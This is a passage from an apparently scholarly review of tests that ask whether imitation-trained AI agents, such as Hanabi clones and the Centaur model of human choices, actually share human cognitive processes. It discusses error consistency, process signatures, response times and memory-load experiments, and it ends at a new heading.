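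These agents learned from rewards, not from human play, so they are not imitation agents. Blüml and colleagues also chose games in which most agents did badly and they expected people to do well, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this contrast would occur in a random sample of changes. The agents also had far more practice than the people. They trained on 200 million frames, or about 926 hours at 60 frames per second, and a person who had spent that long in one maze might also have habits that failed in another.

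*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a behavioral clone of the chess program Stockfish, not of people. On the website Lichess, the model's rating put it ahead of 48.5% of players in standard chess, 42.9% in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and only 8.4% in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. Each comparison is with people playing the same variant, so Horde's difficulty alone cannot explain the drop. But people who play Horde on Lichess have usually practiced it, and the model never had. The ratings also measure strength, and equally strong players can choose quite different moves. One difference was visible in ordinary play. The model receives only the current board, with no record of earlier ones, so opponents could easily get a draw by repeating a position.

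The closest comparison between people and an agent trained to imitate them comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Experienced players agree on conventions that give hints more than their literal meaning. In one convention, a hint about one card means the partner should play a different card.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how much such conventions help. They calculated how often a play should fail if the player knew only what the rules guarantee, then subtracted how often it actually failed. In the clearest human example of the indirect convention, the expected failure rate from the literal information was 69.6%, but people failed only 5.7% of the time. They then cloned human play from 1,700 games and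 measured the clone the same way. The table shows the reduction in failures in percentage points.

| Situation | People | Clone of human play |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just hinted by color | about 51 | 59.9 |
| Color hint to a different card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone learned the common convention but apparently not the rare ones. Only about 1% of plays in its training games followed a color hint to a different card. As a control, Fukushima and Puphal used the same network and amount of data to clone an AI agent, and that clone kept most of the agent's pattern.

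The situations here are rare rather than altered. The clone's partner may explain part of the loss. Two copies of the clone scored zero in every game together, so the researchers paired it with an AI agent that makes little use of the indirect convention. When that partner gives a hint about one card, the hint probably does not mean "play the other one". A clone that had learned the human convention perfectly would misread the hint and fail. The control does not rule this out, because the cloned AI agent had a partner that shared its conventions. Pairing the human clone with experienced players would show whether it had lost the convention or only lacked a partner who used it.

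## Whether predicting human choices means modeling human thought

Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its training data included more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments, whereas the Hanabi clone learned from 1,700 games of one kind. Centaur's developers then tested it on people, stories and tasks that were not in its training data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) argues that a model with this breadth is a step toward a unified theory of the mind. Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well, but doubt that its predictions reveal how people think.

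### What Centaur learns from

Binz and colleagues transcribed the experiments into text by hand. Each transcript records one participant's session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, and the transcript gives each tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the person pressed, and the points they got. The collection, called Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people.

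Centaur started as Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues kept those parameters fixed, added new ones equal in number to 0.15% of the originals, and trained only those. The training is behavioral cloning on text. It applies the usual logarithmic loss only to the participants' responses, so Centaur is not trained to predict the instructions or the results.

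### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training data and compared how well Centaur, the original Llama, and models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task predicted those participants' responses. They then tested on data less like the training data. The table shows the average loss per response, where lower is better.

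| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (a gambling task with three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialized models. Losses in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks offer different choices. Centaur beat the specialized model in all but one of the experiments where there was one to compare. It also predicted people's choices well in six kinds of experiment outside its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

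The comparison somewhat favors Centaur. For the three-option task, the specialized model used settings fitted to a two-option task. As Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, it also used one group of settings for all the new participants, whereas psychologists usually fit them to each person. Centaur can pick up a person's habits from earlier in the transcript. But Llama had the same transcripts, so its higher losses must reflect the lack of training on human choices.

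Binz and colleagues base their case on this breadth. Most psychological theories cover one kind of behavior. Prospect theory, for instance, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or explore. A model of one task may succeed because of a quirk of that task, but a regularity that helps predict how people gamble, remember and reason is more likely to be a fact about people.

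### Habit and planning in the two-step task

The magic-carpet experiment is a version of the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate habit-like choice from planning. In the spaceship version, a player picks one of two ships. One usually flies to the blue planet and the other to the red, but 30% of the time a ship goes to the other planet. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who hands over treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

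Suppose a player takes the blue ship, it strays to the red planet, and an alien there hands over treasure. A habit-like learner becomes more likely to take the blue ship again, because taking it led to treasure. A planner becomes more likely to take the red ship, because that is the usual way to the red planet. The planner works out the value *Q* of a ship from the value *V* of each planet:

$$Q(\text{blue ship}) = 0.7\,V(\text{blue planet}) + 0.3\,V(\text{red planet})$$

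If the chance of treasure is 0.4 on the blue planet and 0.8 on the red one, the blue ship is worth 0.52 and the red ship 0.68. Psychologists call the habit-like strategy model-free and the planning strategy model-based. They usually assume that a person mixes the two,

$$Q = \tau\,Q_{\text{planned}} + (1-\tau)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

and estimate the weight τ from the person's choices.

Binz and colleagues let Centaur play whole games by itself and estimated how much planning each game showed. Some games looked purely habitual, some purely planned and others mixed. The distribution of these estimates had two peaks, as it does for people, so Centaur reproduced the variety among human players as well as their average.

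But τ only summarizes choices, so a high value means only that the choices look planned. A network could produce many such choices by calculating what each ship is worth, or by following a rule such as "after treasure on the unexpected planet, switch ships", which involves no values or probabilities. Psych-101 includes the spaceship version, so Centaur could have learned either method from the transcripts.

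### Scoring the structure behind the choices

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the two-step task to argue that Centaur's process is not human-like. They warn against the "ascription fallacy" of explaining a machine's behavior with the theory that explains the same behavior in people. Their framework, LAPITHS, rates how plausible a system is as a model of cognition. For this task, they ask whether the system updates its estimates after each result, plans using the chances of reaching each planet, remembers its first choice until the result arrives, and has a memory as limited as a person's.

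Centaur gets credit only for remembering. Its structure score is 0.17, which counts for half of the total. Its scores of 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for matching human behavior count for a quarter each:

$$0.5\,(0.17) + 0.25\,(0.37) + 0.25\,(0.96) \approx 0.42$$

Da Pelo and colleagues are surely right about memory capacity. People can hold about three or four items in mind, while Centaur has access to a transcript of up to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Their case on the other two points is weaker. Because Centaur's weights stay fixed during a game, they don't credit it with updating its estimates. But in the psychologists' model, the learning rate and τ stay fixed too, and only the estimated values change. Centaur could recompute such values from the transcript before each choice. They also conclude that Centaur has no explicit representation of the chances of reaching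 each planet, but they did not examine its network. The Othello network developed an internal board without anyone designing one, so Centaur's network needs to be checked for a representation of these chances.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's results without its training. They gave five general language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a file about the game and compared the models' choices with 300 human decisions. The losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, not far above Centaur's 0.51 in the magic-carpet experiment. The researchers call the comparison descriptive because they had to estimate the losses by repeatedly sampling each model's answers.

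A bigger problem is that the file listed where each ship would fly in every round and which aliens would give treasure, while human players had to guess. When the researchers removed the current round's rewards from the file for two of the models, their losses rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Centaur's training was unnecessary, but it supports the broader warning, since the models came close to human choices by using information that no player had.

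### Brain activity and response times

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal numbers could predict brain activity. Using brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, they fitted a linear formula for each person and brain region that predicts activity from those numbers, then tested the formulas on scans they had set aside. Centaur's numbers predicted the activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur's training on choices included no brain data. In a second test, with scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the network's layers.

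Orr, Cranford and colleagues (*Not Even Wrong*, 2025) think that such results reflect the task rather than a shared way of doing it. For example, in a game where aliens can give treasure, a player's brain and a network that predicts the player's choices both have to register whether an alien gave any. A formula that picks out this information will connect the two even if they use it differently.

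Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that similarity to brain activity is easy to achieve. They asked general language models to write down an activity level for 14 brain regions after each choice, and the answers correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. But the instructions included an example of a typical pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may partly have reproduced it. A model that gave the same pattern after every choice could do well on this measure, which compares regions with one another, but it would fail Binz and colleagues' test, which follows changes within each region. Orr and colleagues' objection is more serious because it applies to the test that Binz and colleagues ran.

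The evidence from response times has a similar weakness. According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when they are less certain what to choose. Binz and colleagues found that a formula based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% when the formula used Llama's uncertainty. Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur's uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities it assigns to the choices, so it adds no independent information about processing time. The finding connects Centaur's predictions to something other than choices, but the formula does not describe any steps that take longer in a hard decision.

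### A model that could have fitted anything

Orr and colleagues mainly object that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought, which they consider the basis of a theory of cognition. They compare it with ACT-R and Soar, computer models meant to describe how the mind's parts work together. Such theories rule out some results. For instance, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. But if people's memories did work that way, the same training would presumably have led Centaur to predict it.

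Centaur's fit to the real data therefore does not favor one account of the mind over another. Failure would not have been informative either, because if Centaur's predictions had been no better than chance, psychologists would not have known whether to blame the data, the training method or the type of network. Orr and colleagues call Centaur "not even wrong" for this reason.

Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicts artificial agents badly. In one experiment, players guessed what a human or an artificial agent would do in economic games. Centaur was right about the humans 64% of the time but about the artificial agents only 35% of the time, and people showed the same difference. This is evidence that the trained model has human-like expectations, but it does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the training method would have adapted just as readily to data from another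 kind of mind.

The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Orr and colleagues praise the data set and note that the published Centaur paper moderates an early version's claim to a unified model of cognition. Binz and colleagues now say the next step is to turn the model into a unified theory. In Pylyshyn's terms, they have tested weak equivalence over an unusually wide range of tasks. Orr and colleagues doubt that a model without mechanisms can lead from there to a theory.

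### Taking the task away

Centaur might also be predicting choices without relying much on information about the task. In the two-garden example, someone who has pressed the same key five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the next tree looks like. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat specialized models even without any description of a task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when it wasn't given the earlier choices.

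Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw, chose and received.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.

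Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the misleading instruction. With only the choices, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. They also report that it did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, and that their results do not rule out the general approach. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not responded to questions about these findings by the time the article was published.

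The misleading instruction to always choose J is a poor test of understanding. The transcript that followed showed a person who did not always choose J, so anyone predicting that person's next choice should have ignored the instruction. Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because a reader can often work out the task from the rest of the record. The version with only the choices is the most damaging to Centaur, because it shows that on some tasks, predictions based only on a person's habits can be more accurate than those of a model of how people do the task.

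Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested more tasks and separated the kinds of information more carefully. They trained their own smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss with the changed text}}{\ln k - \text{loss with the original text}}$$

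Here *k* is the number of possible responses, and ln *k* is the loss from guessing. A model with zero loss has an *R* of 1, and one that does no better than guessing has an *R* of 0.

| Text given to the model | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Instructions reduced to the possible responses, details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
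| Only the possible responses and earlier choices | −0.26 |

Hiding the details of what people saw and the results they got accounted for 75.7% of the total loss in performance, so earlier choices alone were not enough in most of these experiments. Appropriately, rearranging earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions when each trial was independent, but did change them when each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

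The negative scores mean that the models did worse than guessing. Missing information alone can't explain this, because a model that lacked information could still give every response the same probability. These models had never trained on text with the details removed, so they may have given high probabilities to wrong responses. Training new models on the reduced text would show how much of the drop comes from the missing details.

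*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur in an unfamiliar domain, using nine studies of how people understand computer code. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's. They also benefited more from information about the task and depended less on earlier answers. Habits in the sequence of choices seem to explain Centaur's success on some tasks but not in general.

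### Predicting one choice and playing a whole game

Most of these tests were logged evaluations, in which Centaur predicted one choice at a time from the person's real history. Letting it play a whole game alone is a closed-loop test, and a harder one. (Binz and colleagues call such runs "open-loop".)

Suppose a person plays two slot machines for 100 rounds, and the better machine becomes the worse one after round 50. The person plays the initially better machine until round 55, then switches to the other for the remaining rounds, so they repeat their previous choice 98 times out of 99. A rule that repeats the previous choice with probability 98/99, regardless of winnings, has a loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

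If the same rule plays alone, it has only about a 10% chance of switching in any ten rounds, including the ten after the machines change. When it predicts the person's choices, it gets only the switch wrong, because its later predictions are based on the person's real history.

Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap in Centaur. On a task like this one, it predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. Their comparison player was a simple learning program, so the experiment did not compare Centaur with people directly.

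Namazova and colleagues used human data from the horizon task to test Centaur. In this task, people choose between two slot machines either once or six times after four practice rounds. People with six choices ahead of them are more willing to try the machine that currently looks worse, since they can use what they learn. They found that Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model did, but did not show this effect when it played the task itself.

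Binz and colleagues had gotten the opposite impression from their own runs of this task. Centaur scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. The two studies used different measures, which may explain the disagreement. A player can explore as much as people do overall without increasing exploration when more choices remain. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for advice on using Centaur, so a simple mistake in running the model seems less likely.

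Centaur did worse still on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Players must discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur persisted with old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people did. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) also reports "wildly implausible behaviour" in response to simple changes to experiments or absurd instructions.

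### Using predictions to find theories

A model can help explain behavior even if its own process is obscure. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three existing theories.

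Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to find what the formula missed, a method called scientific regret minimization. They examined the ten choices where Centaur's predictions most outperformed the formula's. In all ten, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. People evidently considered the experts' reliability even when the number of positive ratings wasn't tied. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two simpler ones. One counts all experts equally, and the other gives each expert half the weight of the one before. The new formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the first formula.

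This is a good case for prediction as a route to explanation. Centaur showed that the remaining choices were not just noise, and the researchers got a formula that anyone can read. But they go too far when they conclude that people combine simple rules *instead of* adding up weighted ratings. If σ is the share given to the rule that favors reliable experts, the average of the two rules gives the experts these weights:

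$$\sigma\,(1,\,0.5,\,0.25,\,0.125) + (1-\sigma)\,(1,1,1,1) = (1,\;1-0.5\sigma,\;1-0.75\sigma,\;1-0.875\sigma)$$

This is a weighted sum of the ratings. With σ = 0.4, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. The older theory that Binz and colleagues reject is also a weighted sum, with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The better fit is evidence for different weights, but a person who mixes two rules would make the same choices as a person who simply uses the new weights.

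Oh and Gobet similarly suggest using their small models to estimate the noise ceiling, the best prediction anyone could make given how variable people are. A psychological theory that falls well short of this ceiling leaves something unexplained. They cite an earlier project that trained networks on 82.8 million moves in a board game called 4-in-a-row and exposed errors in a model of how people plan.

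Such estimates do not require a model of Centaur's size. Orr and colleagues had asked whether 500 million or 1.5 billion parameters might be enough. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. With enough added weights, a model with 600 million parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. In their main comparison of eight models, the losses on new participants were all between 0.509 and 0.537.

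Eighteen experiments outside the training data came from Psych-201, a larger collection introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). On these, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did clearly better. Oh and Gobet therefore trust the ceiling only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. Even there, it may be too low, because they trained all the models in the same way and the models could all have missed the same pattern.

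### What human choices leave open

Centaur is good evidence that people's choices have regularities that carry over from one task to another, and that a network can learn many of them from text. Oh and Gobet's results also suggest that such models use much of the information that participants had, which is part of matching how people decide. The results don't show how the models combine that information, and Centaur already differs clearly from people in having nearly unlimited access to the transcript.

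Memory is worth testing further. Da Pelo and colleagues cite research showing that people plan less in the two-step task when something else occupies their memory. Centaur might reproduce this if a transcript mentioned the distraction, but it could do so by learning what distracted people choose, without having a memory that can be overloaded. An experimenter could instead interfere with Centaur's access to earlier rounds and see whether its choices shift from planning toward habit, as people's do. Researchers have also begun to compare how Centaur and people work through tasks, including in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026).

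Orr and colleagues point out that in many of the experiments, participants saw colors and shapes on a screen and had to respond quickly, whereas Centaur received a written description. Researchers could give people the same description, but nobody has checked whether people would make the same choices with only the text.

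## Tests that separate resemblance from a shared process

Two players can make the same choices but leave different traces of how they made them, such as the time each choice took or the pattern of their mistakes. Psychologists use these traces, called process signatures, to study how people think. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, published in May 2026, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues used them to distinguish people from AI agents with similar scores.

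### Signatures in thirty short tasks

The team recruited 100 people online and kept the results of 97. Three general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each completed the same 30 tasks 50 times. Most of the tasks are classics of cognitive psychology, shortened to at most ten rounds and less than a minute. The models used the same web pages as the people, but they received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as clicking a position, which a program carried out.

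Each task produced one performance score and usually several process features. When people recall a list of digits, the features include how fast accuracy falls as the list gets longer and how often two digits swap places. In a gambling game with four decks of cards, they include how often the player stays with a deck after a win. In a CAPTCHA where the user must click every square that contains a given object, they include the order of the clicks.

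On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. For each task, Rmus and colleagues trained one classifier on the score and another on the process features. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Classifier's information | 13 tasks with matched scores | 17 other tasks |
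|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Process features | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The comparison is slightly unfair because one classifier usually had several numbers to work with and the other had only one. Many of the features are just more detailed descriptions of the answers, such as accuracy on slightly and strongly rotated shapes. Such features are evidence about the process only if psychologists are right about what produces them in people. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that verifies that users are human, so they have an interest in finding differences. Still, the gap between 0.55 and 0.88 is too large to dismiss, and it confirms that behavior can differ greatly even when scores are equal.

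### When a signature becomes a training target

None of those three models is an imitation agent. The team therefore also tested Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices, on three tasks that work as text: the gambling game, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and a game in which players pay to reveal numbers before choosing the row with the higher average. They then trained other language models on these tasks in two ways. One was ordinary behavioral cloning of people's actions. The other added a penalty for process features that differed from the human average:

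$$L = L_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here *f*<sub>k</sub> is the model's value for feature *k*, μ<sub>k</sub> is the human average, σ<sub>k</sub> is how much people vary, and λ and *w*<sub>k</sub> set how much each part counts. If people repeat their previous choice in 40% of rounds and the model does so in 60%, the penalty pushes the model toward 40%, whatever its reason for repeating. The penalty also compares only averages. If half of the people repeated 10% of the time and the other half 70%, a model that consistently repeated 40% of the time would incur no penalty, even though it would match neither group.

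The table shows how far each model's features were from people's, in standard deviations, and how often a classifier labeled a run as human. The last two rows are averages over models of five sizes.

| Model | Distance from people | Labeled human | Labeled human, features not used in training | Labeled human, a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three general models | 1.07 to 1.65 | 0% to 8% | – | – |
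| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% | 43% | – |
| Cloned from actions | 0.40 | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on process features | 0.22 | 66% | 39% | 20% |

Training on human choices, without any process target, brought Centaur much closer to people than the general models were. Training directly on the features produced an even closer match, but most of this extra gain disappeared on features outside the target, and almost all of it disappeared on a different task.

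Classifier results can also be misleading. The classifier labeled 90.5% of runs by the largest model trained on process features as human, yet that model's distance from people was 0.40, the greatest of the five sizes. The classifier was trained to separate people from models that had not been trained on process features, so it may label a run as human because it differs from those models, even if it does not closely resemble a person's.

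A behavioral signature is weaker evidence of a shared process once developers have trained for it. Suppose it appears in 90% of agents that share the human process and in 10% of those that don't. Finding it then multiplies the odds of a shared process by 9. If training makes it appear in 85% of the agents without the human process, finding it multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. Rmus and colleagues suggest continually generating new tasks, so that developers cannot train for all of them. A test can also check how behavior changes when its possible causes change, as well as average behavior.

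### Crossing the cues

The driver who brakes for obstacles and has a dashboard light that comes on one frame later is a simple case. Obstacle and light can combine in four ways:

| Obstacle | Light | Share of logged frames | Obstacle policy | Light policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 15.8% | Brakes | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 0.8% | Brakes | Does not brake |
| No | On | 0.8% | Does not brake | Brakes |
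| No | Off | 82.5% | Does not brake | Does not brake |

The policies differ only in the two middle rows, which make up 1.7% of the frames. A long log contains many such frames, but in all of them the obstacle has only just appeared or left, so a policy that responds to the light looks the same as one that detects obstacles one frame late. An experimenter can tell these two apart by creating a situation the log lacks. For instance, if an obstacle stays in view for three seconds with the light disconnected, only the policy that detects obstacles will brake.

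It is best to report all four rows. The measure that Yue and colleagues used for their toy problem compares only the two middle rows. A policy that brakes for either cue scores zero because it brakes in both rows, even though one has no obstacle. A policy that brakes only when both cues are present also scores about zero because it brakes in neither row, so it runs into obstacles when the light is off. The two rows where the cues agree are a check on the experiment. If the agent no longer brakes for an obstacle with the light on, something else about the edited scene is probably affecting its behavior.

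Editing a scene often changes more than the experimenter intends. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish several kinds of edit to a game. Painting a gray patch over an obstacle is a distortion, because it changes the pixels without changing the state of the game, and the network may react to the patch. Moving the car to a clear stretch of road is a "fat-hand" intervention, because it also changes the view, the distances and perhaps the speed. They recommend changing the state of the game and letting the game draw the new image, so that the agent receives one it could encounter in play. The villager disguised as a tree in Minecraft met this condition.

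People need to be tested on the same four combinations of light and obstacle. Suppose an agent brakes in 20% of the scenes with a light and no obstacle. If people brake in 18% of those scenes because they take the light for a warning, the agent is behaving much as they do, though without the human data its braking would look like a shortcut.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares people and a reinforcement learning agent on two versions of a small game of platforms and ladders. The versions had the same layout, but the second used different textures, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. Forty people finished the original in just under a minute on average, and another forty needed about two minutes for the second version. The agent took about 4 million actions to solve each. The new textures removed information that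 people had relied on and the agent had not. If only the agent had been tested, its steady performance might have looked like a strength.

The researchers then made a larger game and recruited 120 new people for each version, because anyone who had already played would know what to expect. They also recorded each person's route, which was more informative than the finishing time. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced the objects. Human controls can also mislead, because many people gave up before finishing the hardest version, and an average over those who stay can make people look more persistent or more skilled than they are.

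### Removing what people lack or ignore

An agent that acts like a person may depend on information that no person has. Durst and colleagues' Counter-Strike bot receives the positions of opponents behind walls. One could withhold those positions and check whether the bot still moves like a professional. If it does, it does not need them to move that way.

A collapse would be harder to interpret, because the bot may have relied on the positions or may never have been given an input with blanks in it. Replacing the true positions with plausible false ones reduces this problem, because the input still looks normal. The bot could also be retrained with the positions hidden some of the time, as de Haan and colleagues did with their random masks, so that it learns to act without them. But retraining produces a different agent, so its success would show that human-like movement is possible without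 the hidden positions, but not what the original bot used.

The same test works for information that people have but ignore. *Amidar* is an Atari game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, and the screen displays the score. Atrey and colleagues took an agent trained by reinforcement learning and altered the displayed score without changing anything else. In different runs they froze it, reset it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down. The agent collected less reward, typically because it died early, and it did worst when the numbers jumped around. Its play evidently depended on the display. A person would probably notice the jumping numbers and keep playing normally, but the experiment had no human players to confirm this.

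### Whether people and agents make the same mistakes

Two deciders with equal accuracy may fail on different cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare mistakes one case at a time with a measure called error consistency. Both deciders must respond to exactly the same cases. If their accuracies are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong in a share

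$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of cases. If each is right 80% of the time, this is 0.64 + 0.04, so they agree on 68% of cases by chance. Error consistency, written κ, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Agreement on 70% of cases sounds high but gives a κ of only 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. Agreement on 95% gives about 0.84.

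Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to people and image-recognition networks. In one experiment, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. The κ between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was 0.07, and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system did no better. The two networks had a κ of 0.71 with each other, so they shared many mistakes with each other but very few with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a harder test for newer networks, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and networks.

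A high κ does not prove that two deciders work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy, and point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list. Consistent errors are not always necessary either, because two players who use the same strategy will have a κ of about zero if all their errors are random slips of the finger. An agent's κ with people should therefore be compared with the κ between people, and ideally also with the κ between two sessions with the same person. κ also ignores which wrong answer each decider gave, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog and a network that mistakes it for a truck count as consistent.

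The person and the network must also be similarly accurate. In an experiment with silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies must differ on at least 21% of the pictures, which limits their κ to about 0.56. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two deciders are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of responses that one copied from the other, with the rest independent. If their accuracies differ, a low κ may reflect that difference.

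Small samples are another problem. In the example with 70% agreement, 100 trials give a margin of error of roughly 0.28 on either side of 0.06, which does not exclude the 0.33 found between people. With 1,000 trials, the margin is about 0.09. Both margins treat the accuracies as known, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison of 52 networks with people and found that the gap between people and networks held up, but many of the reported differences among the networks were too small for the data to establish. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per decider and an accuracy of around 75%, with a maximum of 90%, because a decider that rarely fails leaves few errors to compare.

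Most moments in a game have no single right action, so to use error consistency, a researcher would need short scenes with a correct response, such as one in which a figure in fog is either an enemy to shoot or a teammate to spare.

### Response times and memory load

People take longer over harder decisions, so timing can reveal something about how they decide. For an agent, the relevant measure is the game time between an event and the response, not processor time, because a typical cloned agent does the same amount of computation for every frame, however hard the decision is.

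A human-like average delay is weak evidence of a shared process, because a developer can easily add one. Simmons and colleagues put delays between their agents and the game, and an agent can also learn timing from recordings. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a chess agent, Allie, whose predicted thinking times correlated with people's at 0.70. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a network predicts a separate range of thinking times for each legal move, in one-second steps up to two minutes. It can predict a quick reply for a forced recapture and a slow one for a dangerous sacrifice. The part of the network that does this is small, takes little computation, and does not compute for longer when it predicts a longer wait. Because these agents match how human thinking time varies with the position, that pattern is no longer good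 evidence of a shared process.

More informative tests change the difficulty in a way the training recordings did not. In a shooting game, a researcher could make enemies fainter and vary the number of doors they might come through, then check whether the agent slows down as much as human players do in each combination. If the agent acts 20 times a second, each response time is accurate only to 50 milliseconds, so detecting small effects takes many trials. A person's keyboard and monitor also add delay, which the researcher should measure and subtract.

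Memory load is harder to equate between people and agents. Psychologists often load people's memory by asking them to remember a string of digits during another task. An agent that receives only the game has no equivalent task. Deleting its older frames removes memories, whereas the digits compete with them for space, so a similar drop in performance would be weak evidence of a shared process. Even in a simulator with an editable memory module, like that of Chi and colleagues, the researcher has to decide how to represent a busy memory.

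It is fairer to put the load in the game. Suppose several enemies each go behind one of two doors, and after a pause the game asks for the location of one of them. If a player can keep track of four and guesses about the rest, accuracy with *n* enemies is

$$\frac{4}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{n} \qquad (n \ge 4)$$

This gives 100% for four enemies, 83% for six and 75% for eight. An agent with a perfect record of the past would stay at 100%, and one with no memory would stay at 50%. Varying the length of the pause could also distinguish people from an agent whose input covers the last 6.4 seconds, like the Minecraft agent VPT. Such an agent might remember any number of enemies for six seconds and none after seven. People also forget over time, but probably not every enemy at once.

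Comparing the kinds of error is also useful. In the digit tasks that Rmus and colleagues used, one feature is whether the first and last digits are easier to recall than the middle ones. If people mostly confuse enemies that moved one after the other but the agent's errors are spread evenly, equal accuracy would not be evidence that they use the same kind of memory.

### What internal inspection can prove

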